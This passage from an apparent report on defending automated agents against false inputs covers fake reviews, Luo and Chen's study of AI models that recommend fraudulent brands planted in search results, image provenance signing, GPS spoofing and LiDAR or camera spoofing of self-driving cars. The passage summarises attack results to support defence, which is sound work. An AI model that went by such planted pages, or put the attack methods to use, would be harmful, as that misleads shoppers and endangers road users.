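Account history helps against new accounts that exist only to post a few five-star reviews. The checks based on phones coming near one another, described in the section on traffic reports, have no equivalent for reviewers who never leave home, so platforms look at an account's age, its past purchases and how its ratings compare with other people's. This disadvantages honest newcomers, whose first review looks much like a fake one. Osborne also found that review brokers have kept up with improved detection.

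Anomaly detection can look at the product instead of the reviewer. If a product normally gets μ reviews a week and they arrive independently, the weekly number varies by about √μ, so a simple measure of a burst of x reviews is

z = (x − μ) / √μ

If a product usually gets 9 reviews a week, a week with 30 gives z = 7, which would almost never happen by chance. But a sale or a mention on television might also cause such a burst, so it justifies a closer look but doesn't prove fraud. Fake reviews posted gradually cause no burst, so this check misses them.

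Shared reviewers give stronger evidence. If one product has m reviewers and another has n, out of N active reviewers on the site, about mn/N people would review both by chance. With 200 reviewers for each product and 10 million on the site, the expected overlap is 0.004 people. Even five shared reviewers would be surprising unless people often buy the products together, like a printer and its ink.

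Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and their co-authors showed in 2022 that this works on real fraud. They watched the Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, so they knew directly which Amazon products sellers had bought reviews for, and they found that shared reviewers linked those products closely. Sellers can easily change the wording of fake reviews, but those who use the same market draw on the same limited pool of reviewers.

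Few detectors can learn from such direct evidence. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that traditional detectors rely on rules of thumb or on examples already labelled as fraud, which limits them against new schemes. According to the survey, language models should generalise better because they have broader knowledge. That seems plausible for suspicious wording, but a fake review can contain exactly the same words as an honest one.

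The 2017 study suggests that verification for map listings should limit how many businesses one address or owner can register. If a single mailbox can receive hundreds of posted codes, each listing costs a fraudster little. A code also proves only that someone can receive mail at the address. Where trades such as locksmiths are licensed, a licence check would show more, but an assistant would need access to the register.

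### Filtering what the assistant reads

Assistants can also defend themselves, with or without the platforms' help. Luo and Chen tried four ways:

| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands | 10.5 percentage points more | Not measured |
| Allowing only brands the model would name without searching | 95% removed | 68% |
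| Allowing only brands that several of the pages mention | 90% removed | 63% |
| Moving edited sources up the results and user-written pages down | 17% removed | None |

The sceptical instruction raised the rate of fake recommendations by an average of 24 points on the six closed models, and by 44 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think it drew the models' attention to a brand they would otherwise have ignored. In a related experiment on two small models, switching off step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate by 9 and 18 points. Yet when models recognised the fake and rejected it, they had reasoned about six times as long as when it fooled them. A little suspicion seems to make models easier to fool, while prolonged scrutiny seems to protect them, though the evidence for prolonged scrutiny is only a correlation.

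The two filters catch nearly all the fakes but also throw out about two thirds of the good answers. They would favour famous brands over new ones, which is unfair to small sellers and defeats much of the purpose of searching. The second filter also weakens as the share of false pages grows. Changing the order of the pages was less effective but lost no good answers, so it is a reasonable default, especially since the first page had so much influence. However, it does not detect fraud, and it would help a fake review on a respectable site.

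A filter that discards 63% of genuine recommendations may still be right for some purchases. Someone looking for a car seat or a food supplement might accept a short list of well-known products. The filter is less suitable for restaurant searches, where a bad suggestion does little harm and people would miss the variety.

### Limits on what an agent may buy

If an agent cannot reliably recognise a fake, its owner can limit what a mistake costs. The owner might set a maximum price, restrict it to approved shops, and require a person's confirmation before it pays a new seller or buys something nobody asked for. The largest possible loss is then roughly

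maximum price × number of purchases before someone checks

An agent limited to $50 per purchase and four purchases between checks can lose at most about $200 before the next check. Unlike the protection from any detector, this limit doesn't depend on how convincing the fraud is.

The limits need to be outside the model, for instance in the payment service, just as the robots in Chepuri and Srivastava's system could act only within a signed mission. Instructions to the model are a poor substitute. The sceptical instruction did harm, and when Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore a product's position on the page, it made no significant difference.

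A list of approved shops works well against copied websites, because the agent checks the address against the list instead of judging how the page looks. It does not protect against fake reviews within an approved marketplace. It also excludes small shops, which scam sites are already pushing out of chatbots' answers. Asking a person to confirm the first purchase from each new shop is a compromise, provided the request shows the shop's address and not only the agent's summary. A spending limit does not prevent the purchase of cheap but dangerous products, such as a faulty $15 charger.

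### The law on fake reviews

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned writing, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews attributed to people who do not exist. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on businesses that knowingly break the rule. Platforms do not break it merely by hosting fake reviews written by others.

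The agency had pursued such cases before the rule existed. In 2023 the supplement maker Bountiful agreed to pay $600,000 over claims that it had merged separate products on Amazon so that new ones inherited the ratings and reviews of established ones. Real customers had written those reviews, but about different products. In December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies under the new rule.

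British law requires more of platforms. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and concealed payments for reviews, and required anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. It had already obtained commitments from Google in January 2025, including warnings on the profiles of British businesses that use fake reviews, and Amazon made similar commitments that June.

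Canada is at an earlier stage. Its Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews, including whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake ones up. Osborne notes that the bureau has made no finding against Amazon. She wants the law to require platforms to detect and report fraud, partly because many brokers are outside Canada and partly because campaigns to educate shoppers have had little effect.

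Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with sellers and review sites in mind. The British duty also covers information derived from reviews, such as an average rating, so it could arguably extend to an assistant that summarises reviews or ranks products by them. If regulators take that view, the assistant's maker would have to show what it does to keep fake reviews out of its answers.

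## Proof of origin and comparison of sources

Some cameras and phones now attach a signed record of origin to each photograph. AI-generated fakes have made buyers' photographs less useful as evidence, and these records could partly reverse that. An agent could use them when it assesses a review, a business listing or a report of a blocked road.

Proof of origin shows where a reading came from, but the reading can still be false. Galileo's authentication tags (OSNMA) stay valid when someone rebroadcasts the signal, and a fingerprinted laser pulse still matches after bouncing off a mirror. Weckert's 99 phones would probably have passed device attestation, and a paid reviewer can have a verified purchase. To check whether a genuine source is giving a true reading, an agent has to compare the reading with other evidence.

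### What the signature covers

C2PA calls its signed records Content Credentials. Making and checking one takes five steps:

1. The camera or editing program lists statements about the picture, such as when and where somebody took it, how they edited it and whether they used AI.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, h = H(picture). Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash.
3. It combines h with the statements and signs them with a private key. The signed record usually travels inside the picture file.
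4. The recipient's software recalculates the hash, compares it with h, and checks the signature with the signer's public key.
5. The software also checks the signer's certificate, which links the key to a company or device. The certificate should be on a trusted list, and nobody should have revoked it.

If a signed picture passes the signature check, neither the picture nor the statements signed with it have changed since signing. But the signer's statements could have been false from the start. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) therefore advise that trust in a picture should depend on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

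Suppose someone leans a homemade "Road closed" sign against a barrier on an open road, photographs it with a camera that signs its images, and sends the picture to a map service. The file passes every check, because a real camera took the picture at the stated time and nobody edited it. Signing the images from a vehicle's own camera would help against someone who replaced them on their way to the computer, but the camera would still sign a picture of a doctored stop sign.

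The easiest scene to stage is a picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject rather than a flat display. The signing licence costs $24.99 a year and covers only still images. Sony states in a footnote that the service does not verify the truth of claims about what a photo shows. The homemade road sign would probably pass the depth check, since it stands on a real road.

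Cameras differ in how well they protect the signing key. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results and needs secure hardware for signing. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo taken with its standard camera app. Writing for Google, Lynch and Hanna (2025) said the app had reached the highest security level C2PA then defined.

Apple went further in September 2026 with Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains that the image sensor signs the raw data before the data leave the chip. Each sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases it. Apple also uses a private AI model to test whether the raw data look like the output of one of its sensors, and it can revoke all the images from a sensor if its pictures drift too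 far from the expected output. Users have to switch the feature on. Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the analysis catches photographs of screens.

An agent can infer very little from a missing signature, because screenshots drop the record and some social networks remove it when a user uploads a picture. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned media. An invisible watermark can help software find a lost record, but it can also contradict the signature. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture that has both a validly signed claim that a person made it and a watermark that marks it as AI-generated. Both checks pass because neither takes account of the other, so an agent that reads only one of them would have no sign of a problem.

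### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Eight days later it confirmed a fault, and it then suspended the service. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that a flaw in one shooting mode could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He eventually obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

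The camera used its key correctly, but on something it should not have signed, so the signature gave no protection even though nobody had broken the cryptography.

Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. However, the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's pictures still passed until he forced the tools to do so. Owners who already had a certificate could also keep signing new pictures until they next connected the camera to Nikon's online service. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could and that the remaining fix was up to the checking tools' maintainers.

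In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found problems beyond a single camera, in version 2.2 of the C2PA standard and in several checking programs. Programs that followed the rules accepted signatures made with certificates known to be compromised, and different programs gave inconsistent results for the same material. The standard allowed the hash to leave out part of a file, where alterations could go unnoticed, and the trusted time of a signature could be changed. C2PA adopted some of their proposed improvements in version 2.3, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Young and colleagues add that certificates under version 2.3 can state how secure the signing device is, which would let an agent give less weight to a picture from a poorly protected camera.

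Anyone who relies on signatures should find out how the signer revokes a bad key and whether the agent's software will detect the revocation. Detection is harder for a drone or delivery robot that is often offline, because its list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

### Who checks signatures today

Very few pictures have a signature to check. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, looks for C2PA records in images it collects from websites. In July 2026, its *C2PA content credentials* reported 15 in a sample of 6,845, or 0.22%. Thirteen passed every check, one had an expired certificate, and one had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network recompresses an image. The certificates came from OpenAI, IPTC itself, Adobe and Canva, and none came from a camera maker. An agent that accepted only signed pictures would have discarded 99.8% of this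 sample and kept several made with OpenAI's tools.

Tools for checking a file's origin have become easier to find in 2026. IT Brief New Zealand reported in May that Google was adding C2PA checks to its Gemini app, with Search and Chrome to follow. Google Messages has shown C2PA records on Android since September, but Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, notes that the app doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake. In both cases, users have to request the check for each file.

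Social networks are less consistent. In March 2026 a journalist at Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five networks that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, with labels on 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Part of the fault lay with the makers of the AI tools, since Meta did not seem to attach C2PA records to its own AI's output. The audit tested labels on AI-generated media, so it doesn't show how well the networks handle signed photographs from cameras. It does suggest that an agent should check the original file itself rather than rely on a platform's label.

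### Testing a satellite position against the car's own movement

A vehicle can check its satellite position without relying on any outside signal. It starts from an earlier position and adds up its own movement since then, a technique called dead reckoning. Wheel sensors measure the distance rolled, s, and inertial sensors measure the heading, θ, clockwise from north. After a short step the new position is

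east = old east + s sin θ
north = old north + s cos θ

A radio transmitter cannot change how far the wheels have turned. But small errors accumulate. If a tyre is 1% smaller than the software assumes, the calculated distance is off by 10 metres after a kilometre. Inertial sensors without wheel data drift much faster, because a constant error b in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½bt² after time t. With b = 0.05 m/s², the error is 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

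The car's computer then has two positions with some distance d between them. A gap is normal, since both have errors, so the test compares it with the gap to be expected. If the satellite position has a standard deviation of 3 metres in each horizontal direction and the dead-reckoned one has 4 metres, the combined figure is

σ = √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres

and the test value, the squared normalised error, is

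q = d²/σ²

A gap of 30 metres gives q = 30²/5² = 36. If nothing is wrong and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance that q exceeds some value x in two dimensions is e^(−x/2). Chance alone exceeds 13.8 once in a thousand tests. It would exceed 36 about once in 66 million, so this gap almost certainly has another cause. (If the errors differ by direction, engineers use the matrix form q = dᵀS⁻¹d, where d is the gap as a vector and S describes the combined errors.)

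The strength of the test depends on how accurate the dead reckoning is. With σ = 5 metres, a limit of 13.8 corresponds to a gap of about 18.6 metres. If σ has grown to 10 metres by the time the car leaves a long tunnel, the same 30-metre gap gives q = 9, which is under the limit. A value at least that high occurs by chance about once in 90 tests. Better wheel and inertial sensors therefore make spoofing easier to detect.

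A high value shows only that the two positions disagree. A wheel spinning on ice could cause this, as could buildings that reflect or block the satellite signals. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of spoofing and phones, reports that the deviations also grew in places with strong reflections and weak signals. A limit chosen on an open road will raise too many alarms in a city centre. The survey also describes simpler versions of this comparison for phones, whose inertial sensors are cheap and less accurate. One compares the average movement measured by the inertial sensors over a short period with the average measured by satellite.

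### Slow errors

Gradual errors in the satellite position are harder to catch than sudden jumps, partly because most navigation systems don't keep dead reckoning separate from the satellite position for long. They blend the two continuously with a Kalman filter, which uses each new satellite position to correct the running estimate. If that position is slightly wrong, the correction is too, and the next comparison starts from an estimate that already contains part of the error. Each gap between the estimate and the satellite position can then look normal on its own.

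Published defences respond by adding up evidence over time. If n readings have independent errors and the same small offset b, the test value for their average is

q = nb²/σ²

With σ = 5 metres, a constant offset of 5 metres gives q = 1 in a single reading, which is unremarkable. Averaging 25 readings raises q to 25. In practice the gain is smaller because errors in successive readings are correlated. Collecting the readings also takes time.

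*Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reports how long earlier methods took to detect spoofing. One needed 15 seconds to detect a fairly obvious drift of 5 metres per second, by which time an initially correct position would be 75 metres off. Another, designed for low-cost inertial sensors, took three minutes. The paper calls both delays unacceptably long for an automated vehicle. Either might be acceptable for a cargo tracker, which a dispatcher can check over several minutes.

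The paper's own defence makes a much finer comparison. A receiver can measure very small movements by tracking the phase of the satellite's radio wave, whose wavelength is only about 19 centimetres. A car on an ordinary road constantly makes such movements as it passes over bumps and dips, and they appear both in its inertial sensor readings and in the phase of a genuine signal. Someone transmitting false signals would have to reproduce every bump as it happened, which the researchers consider very difficult. The method works with inexpensive inertial sensors, whereas earlier versions from aviation either reacted slowly or needed costly ones.

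A second position that does not drift can also be used to catch slow errors. A self-driving car can match its LiDAR scan to a stored map, and the error of that match does not grow with the distance driven. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) applies this idea to whatever other position information a device has. For a phone, this might be a rough location from mobile masts or Wi-Fi networks. A rough location can't reveal a small offset, but it limits how far a false position can drift before the two clearly disagree.

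### Cameras and LiDAR together

Most self-driving cars combine camera and LiDAR data (sensor fusion), mainly to detect objects more accurately. Any protection against spoofing is a side benefit, and how much there is depends on the design. Some programs detect objects separately in each sensor's data and then match the results. Others use the camera to decide where to look in the LiDAR scan, or feed both into a single neural network. Only the first design produces two separate sets of detections that a later program can compare.

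*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the first systematic test of camera-LiDAR fusion against LiDAR spoofing. The team added false LiDAR points to recorded drives and tested eight detection programs, three that used only LiDAR and five that also used cameras.

Fusion worked well against simple attacks, which put a false car where the camera showed none. Without any special defence, three of the fusion programs generally accepted the false car less than 5% of the time, and some less than 1%. A fourth was still vulnerable, but nearly 40% of the objects it reported were false even without an attack.

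The researchers then tried false LiDAR points that agreed with the camera picture. A single camera shows an object's direction but doesn't measure its distance, so its picture can't be used to rule out a LiDAR reading that puts a real car nearer or further away than it is. All eight programs were vulnerable to this attack. For real cars between 15 and 40 metres away, the researchers could nearly always find a version that produced a false object. At 35 metres, they could make seven of the eight programs miss about half the real cars. In a simulator, false objects that moved consistently over time also misled Apollo, a complete driving system from Baidu.

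These figures overstate the danger on the road. The researchers counted a car as vulnerable if at least one of the many versions they tried worked, so "nearly always" is not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Most of the attacks were simulated, and the physical demonstration used the older type of sensor found in most early LiDAR research. The attacker must also control the distance of the false points, which is much harder with newer sensors because they randomise their timing. The attack requires a laser system and the skill to use it, so it is well beyond an unsophisticated attacker.

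Still, the study gives a good idea of what fusion can check. A camera provides independent evidence of whether an object is there and in which direction, but only weak evidence of its distance. To check distance, the vehicle would need a second measurement, for instance from radar or another LiDAR sensor.

Hallyburton's team also found that a defence can create a new weakness. One program rejected any object that appeared physically impossible, such as a car that laser pulses seemed to pass through. When the researchers added false points to the scan, real cars looked impossible too, and the program deleted more than 40% of the real cars 50 metres away. A second defence, which looked for an object's missing "shadow" in the scan, did worse than its inventors had reported. The inventors had tuned it on their test data and given it the objects' true positions, which are not available to a car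 on the road.

Later research has shown that the camera can also be the vulnerable sensor. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024), Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues attacked six newer fusion models with patterns that only the camera could see, leaving the LiDAR data correct. All six models failed to some degree, and in one set of tests a standard accuracy score fell from 0.824 to 0.353. If a network combines both inputs early, a false one may corrupt the correct one. Designing such a pattern takes an expert, as it does for stickers on road signs.

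The most realistic LiDAR tests since then provide little evidence about fusion. The 2025 experiment that hid a pedestrian at 60 km/h used the sensor manufacturer's own detection software, and the car that stopped for a phantom in a mirror had a single LiDAR sensor. A camera would probably have helped in both cases in daylight.

How much it helps also depends on what the vehicle does when the sensors disagree:

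| Rule for braking | To cause a false stop, an attacker must fool | To hide a real object, an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report the object | Both | Either one |
| One report is enough | Either one | Both |

The first rule gives a smoother ride, but the second is safer for pedestrians. Missing a person is usually worse than stopping for nothing, so a sensible compromise is to slow down when one sensor reports an object and brake hard when both do or when the object is close.

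### Checking signs against a map

A map can serve as a second source for road signs. The vehicle uses its position and direction to find the signs recorded for that stretch of road, then compares them with what the camera reads. Many drivers already use a simple form of this. European rules have required speed-limit assistants in new cars since July 2024, and makers may base them on a camera, a map or both.

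Comparing the camera's output with a map works best for permanent signs that someone has hidden. If the map shows a stop sign at the next junction, the car can stop there even if a sticker prevents the camera from recognising the sign. A false permanent sign, such as a 25 mph limit in the middle of a motorway, is also fairly easy to doubt.

Temporary signs are much harder to check against a map, because a genuine roadworks sign put up that morning is often missing from it, as a fake one would be. Rejecting every unmapped sign would send cars into real roadworks. The car could follow whichever source is more cautious, which protects it when a stop sign is hidden but lets a false low speed limit slow it down. On a fast road, braking suddenly for such a limit could cause a crash, so it would be better to slow gradually while looking for other evidence, such as cones, barriers or the speed of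 other traffic.

The map must also be right. If the council moves a sign and the map isn't updated, every passing car will report a mismatch, and an operator who gets many such reports may start to ignore them. If the map company updates its signs automatically from the cameras of passing cars, a fake sign that fools enough of them could end up on the map, and the comparison would then confirm the fake.

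### When two sources are wrong together

Suppose two sources are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of cases. Now suppose that a shared cause misleads both of them in 2% of cases, and that each is still wrong 5% of the time overall. In the other 98% of cases, each source has to be wrong with probability r, where

0.02 + 0.98r = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.031

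Both are then wrong in

0.02 + 0.98r² ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1% of cases. That is more than eight times the independent figure, although neither source has become any less accurate.

A third source of the same kind hardly helps. Three independent sources would all be wrong in about 0.0125% of cases (one in 8,000), but if the shared cause affects all three, the figure is still just over 2%. Most of the benefit comes from adding a source that the shared cause cannot affect, even if it is less accurate.

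The calculation probably understates the defender's problem. Two sources with unrelated faults will usually be wrong in different ways, so comparing them reveals a problem. A shared cause tends to give both the same wrong answer, and comparing them then makes the agent more confident in it. The 5% and 2% are also made-up rates for ordinary operation, whereas an attacker chooses when the error happens.

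Real systems have plenty of shared causes:

| Sources that seem separate | What they share |
|---|---|
| Accident reports on Waze and Google Maps | Google Maps copied reports from Waze |
| A ship's own position and those its neighbours broadcast | All come from satellite receivers in the same area |
| A GPS position and the time on the same device | Both may come from the same signals |
| GPS and Galileo | The frequency of their main civil signals, so one jammer can block both |
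| A camera and a LiDAR sensor in heavy rain | The weather |
| A road sign and the map entry for it | The vehicle's position, if the car uses it to look up the entry |
| Several web pages that praise one product | Possibly one paid campaign |

The Waze case is the best documented, but the tests are more than eight years old and the services may since have changed how they exchange reports. Because Google copied the false accidents but not the false jams, comparing the two maps could reveal false traffic speeds but not false accidents. A second source can therefore be useful for checking one kind of information but not another.

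To find these links, a defender can trace every input back to the physical event or person it came from, and count inputs with the same origin as one. For a satellite position, the defender would check whether the second position reading on the dashboard comes from the wheels, a mobile network or another app that reads the same receiver. Apps on one phone usually share its location service, so five of them can agree on a false position. Suppliers may not volunteer their sources. A map company might buy its road closures from a competitor and change supplier without telling its customers. An operator can ask for the origin of each feed in the contract, and also compare the errors of two feeds over several months. If both are often wrong at the same times and places, they probably share a source, even if the suppliers' documents list different ones.

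## Alarms and safe responses

When two sources conflict, or one gives strange data, an agent needs a rule for raising an alarm and a plan for how to respond. The plan matters at least as much as the rule, because most alarms are likely to be false and some responses are themselves dangerous.

### Three kinds of detector

Physical plausibility rules reject readings that cannot be true. If a van's reported position moves a distance d in time t, one such rule is

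d/t ≤ v

where v is the van's top speed. A jump of two kilometres in one second would mean 7,200 km/h, so the position must be wrong. A developer needs to know only the vehicle's limits, and needs no recordings of past attacks. Aircraft could use more rules like this. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation wants better software filters for big jumps in position and time, as Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*. Meanwhile crews do some of the checking by hand. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) advises them to compare satellite time with other clocks, and *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* suggests setting a mechanical watch before departure.

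These rules go out of date slowly because the laws of physics don't change, but exceptions to them tend to stay in place after they're needed. For example, a developer might switch off the speed rule for vans on a ferry and never switch it back on. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found this pattern in computer security, where the exceptions people add to suppress false alarms pile up and stay.

Statistical models describe the normal range of an input and raise an alarm when a reading falls far outside it. The consistency test for satellite positions is one example. Such a model needs clean past data, often for each place and time of day, since traffic at 15 km/h may be normal on a street at 5 pm and very odd at 5 am. It goes out of date when the street gets a new speed limit or a nearby bridge closes. Updating the model continuously helps, but it can then also come to treat a false change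 as normal if the change is gradual.

Frequent testing also adds false alarms. If a limit is exceeded by chance once in a thousand tests, a car that runs the test every second would average 3.6 false alarms an hour.

Learned detectors use a neural network or similar program to learn from recordings what normal input looks like. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines machine learning with a mathematical model of the vehicle. The main advantage of learned detectors is that they can catch attacks nobody has seen before. But if a detector's model of normal behaviour is inaccurate, it may miss attacks and raise false alarms.

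These detectors probably become unreliable soonest, because a new sensor or an unfamiliar road can make ordinary input look abnormal. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) gives an idea of the effect, although it tested a monitor for conflicts with other road users, not a spoofing detector. The monitor raised a false alarm about once every three minutes on city recordings without such conflicts, and once every eight seconds on motorway recordings from a different collection. Both samples were short and the recordings had different frame rates, so the comparison is rough.

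All three kinds work better if they don't react immediately. One common method, hysteresis, switches an alarm on when a score passes a high limit and off only when the score falls below a lower one, so the alarm doesn't flicker. *LSRE* (2025) used a filter of this kind on a learned detector of driving risks. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the share of video frames with a false alarm fell from 8.29% to 0.98%. The drawback is usually a short delay before a real alarm.

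### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that somebody spoofs one trip in 10,000. A detector catches 99% of the spoofed trips and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. A million trips would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed trips | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest trips | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. In general, if p is the share of trips that somebody spoofs, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate on honest trips, then

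share of alarms that are real = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about 50%. Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on the "base-rate fallacy", which *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites, covers the same problem in computer intrusion detection.

The figure of one in 10,000 is only an example, because nobody knows how often people spoof vehicles. *CATS* (2025), a study of vehicles that share sensor data, estimated the chance that a vehicle is reporting false information at about one in 2.8 million, but excluded malicious reports for lack of data.

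The rate also varies widely by location. In April 2025, interference affected 27.4% of flights in the airspace that six northern European states studied. If the detector in the example worked equally well on that interference, about 97% of its alarms there would be real. So an alarm that justifies only a very mild response over Kansas can justify a strong one near Kaliningrad.

A second test can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the agent runs one whenever the first test raises an alarm, and it has the same error rates but makes its errors independently. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the confirmed alarms would be real. The agent would also miss one more attack in a million trips. Much of the improvement disappears if the two tests share a weakness. For example, if tall buildings set off both tests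 in a tenth of the false alarms, about 1,090 false alarms would be confirmed instead of 100, and only 8% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

False alarms are also easier to tolerate when the first response does little harm. The first test alone gives 101 false alarms for every real one, so a response is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 101 times as much harm in a real attack as it causes in a false alarm. Slowing down might delay the agent by five seconds, which adds up to about eight minutes for each attack caught. Stopping in the road for ten minutes each time would block traffic for nearly 17 hours per attack caught. A sensible agent would therefore slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the second test also raised an alarm, or if it was about to hit something.

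False-alarm percentages can be compared between detectors only if they are percentages of the same thing. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested alarms meant to predict when a driver would take over from a car's automation. At one setting, the alarm caught 57.1% of takeovers, with a false-alarm rate of 5.3% counted by short intervals and 10.0% counted by longer windows. A stricter setting reduced the rate per longer window to 2.3% but caught only 33.1% of takeovers. Operators need to know the number of false alarms per hour, which these percentages don't give.

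Even a very low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for a large fleet. Waymo's robotaxis drive about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. One false alarm every 10,000 miles would mean 400 a week.

### False terrain warnings in aircraft

Airline crews have the most experience with false alarms from spoofing. An aircraft's terrain warning system compares its satellite position with a database of the ground ahead, so a false position can trigger an order to climb. In March 2024, Captain Dan Carey of American Airlines heard "pull up!" over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, far above any mountain (Tong and Churchill, 2024, *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*).

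Carey knew that the warning was false, but it is much harder to be sure near the ground. CANSO describes a crew who were cleared to land in good weather in April 2024 when they responded to a ground-proximity warning. They climbed from 1,800 to 6,500 feet without telling air traffic control, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing levels off at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft happened to be above them.

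One air traffic region beside a conflict zone received 2,653 reports of jamming and spoofing in 2024. These included 32 ground-proximity warnings and nine uncoordinated climbs, one of which brought two aircraft too close together at about 38,000 feet. CANSO considers fast, uncoordinated climbs the most serious effect on air traffic control. They are more dangerous because "pull up" alerts take priority over alerts about other aircraft, so a false terrain warning can suppress a real alert about a nearby plane.

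Pilots who get used to discounting false warnings may dismiss a real one, Coen George of the Dutch airline pilots' association told The Irish Times in *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025). Dutch pilots had encountered false GPS positions 983 times in ten months. Ron Hay, head of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that the warnings were "becoming normalized", and another pilot said crews sometimes have to switch off the terrain alarm. The FAA warns that trust in cockpit systems can be hard to regain. In a 2024 poll of 2,000 flight crew, 70% rated their concern about spoofing and flight safety as very high or extreme, according to the RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024).

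This is mostly testimony about a risk, and it doesn't show how often crews have dismissed a real warning. The worry is still reasonable, because crews may carry a sensible habit into a situation where it is dangerous. At cruising height in a spoofed area, nearly every terrain warning is false, so they are usually right to ignore it. On an approach in cloud, the warning could be real and they would have only seconds to respond.

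False alarms also cost money. An airliner spent a week on the ground after a false warning in 2025, the RNT Foundation reports in *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* (2025).

### Brakes that obey every reading

Automatic brakes never stop relying on their sensors, which causes problems of its own. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated a car with two common safety systems: emergency braking, which acts when a collision seems imminent, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. The study imitated the effects of known LiDAR attacks by adding errors directly to the list of detected objects. With correct input, the car braked hard only for real hazards.

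A phantom object made the car brake hard in 41.8% of motorway runs, although most of these phantoms lasted only a fraction of a second. When the car in front briefly vanished from the object list, the simulated car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The braking system had treated the reappearing car as a new object and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds, or nearly 17 metres of travel at 100 km/h. Objects that flickered in and out made the car alternately brake and accelerate in about half the runs.

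Both systems did what their designers intended. The designers had assumed that sensor errors would be rare, brief and unrelated to one another, and an attacker can break all three assumptions. Ganiuly and colleagues then added three simple safeguards without changing the sensors or trying to detect the attack:

| Safeguard | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Brake hard only for objects that persist over several scans | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
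| Limit how abruptly the braking force can change | Alternate braking and accelerating gone in 78.5% of affected runs |
| Slow down when detections become unstable | Collisions with a vanishing car down from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs |

Slowing down increased travel time by 6.8%, a small delay for such a large reduction in crashes. With all three safeguards on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency stops by 54.1%.

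The persistence rule filters out brief phantoms but not ones that last, such as the phantom wall in the roadside laser experiment, which remained for as long as the attack did. The rule also delays braking for a real pedestrian who steps out suddenly. The study is a simulation with simple braking rules and no cameras, so its percentages don't predict how often a commercial robotaxi would crash. They are better evidence that a modest fallback can prevent many crashes even while the false input continues.

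### From dropping an input to asking a person

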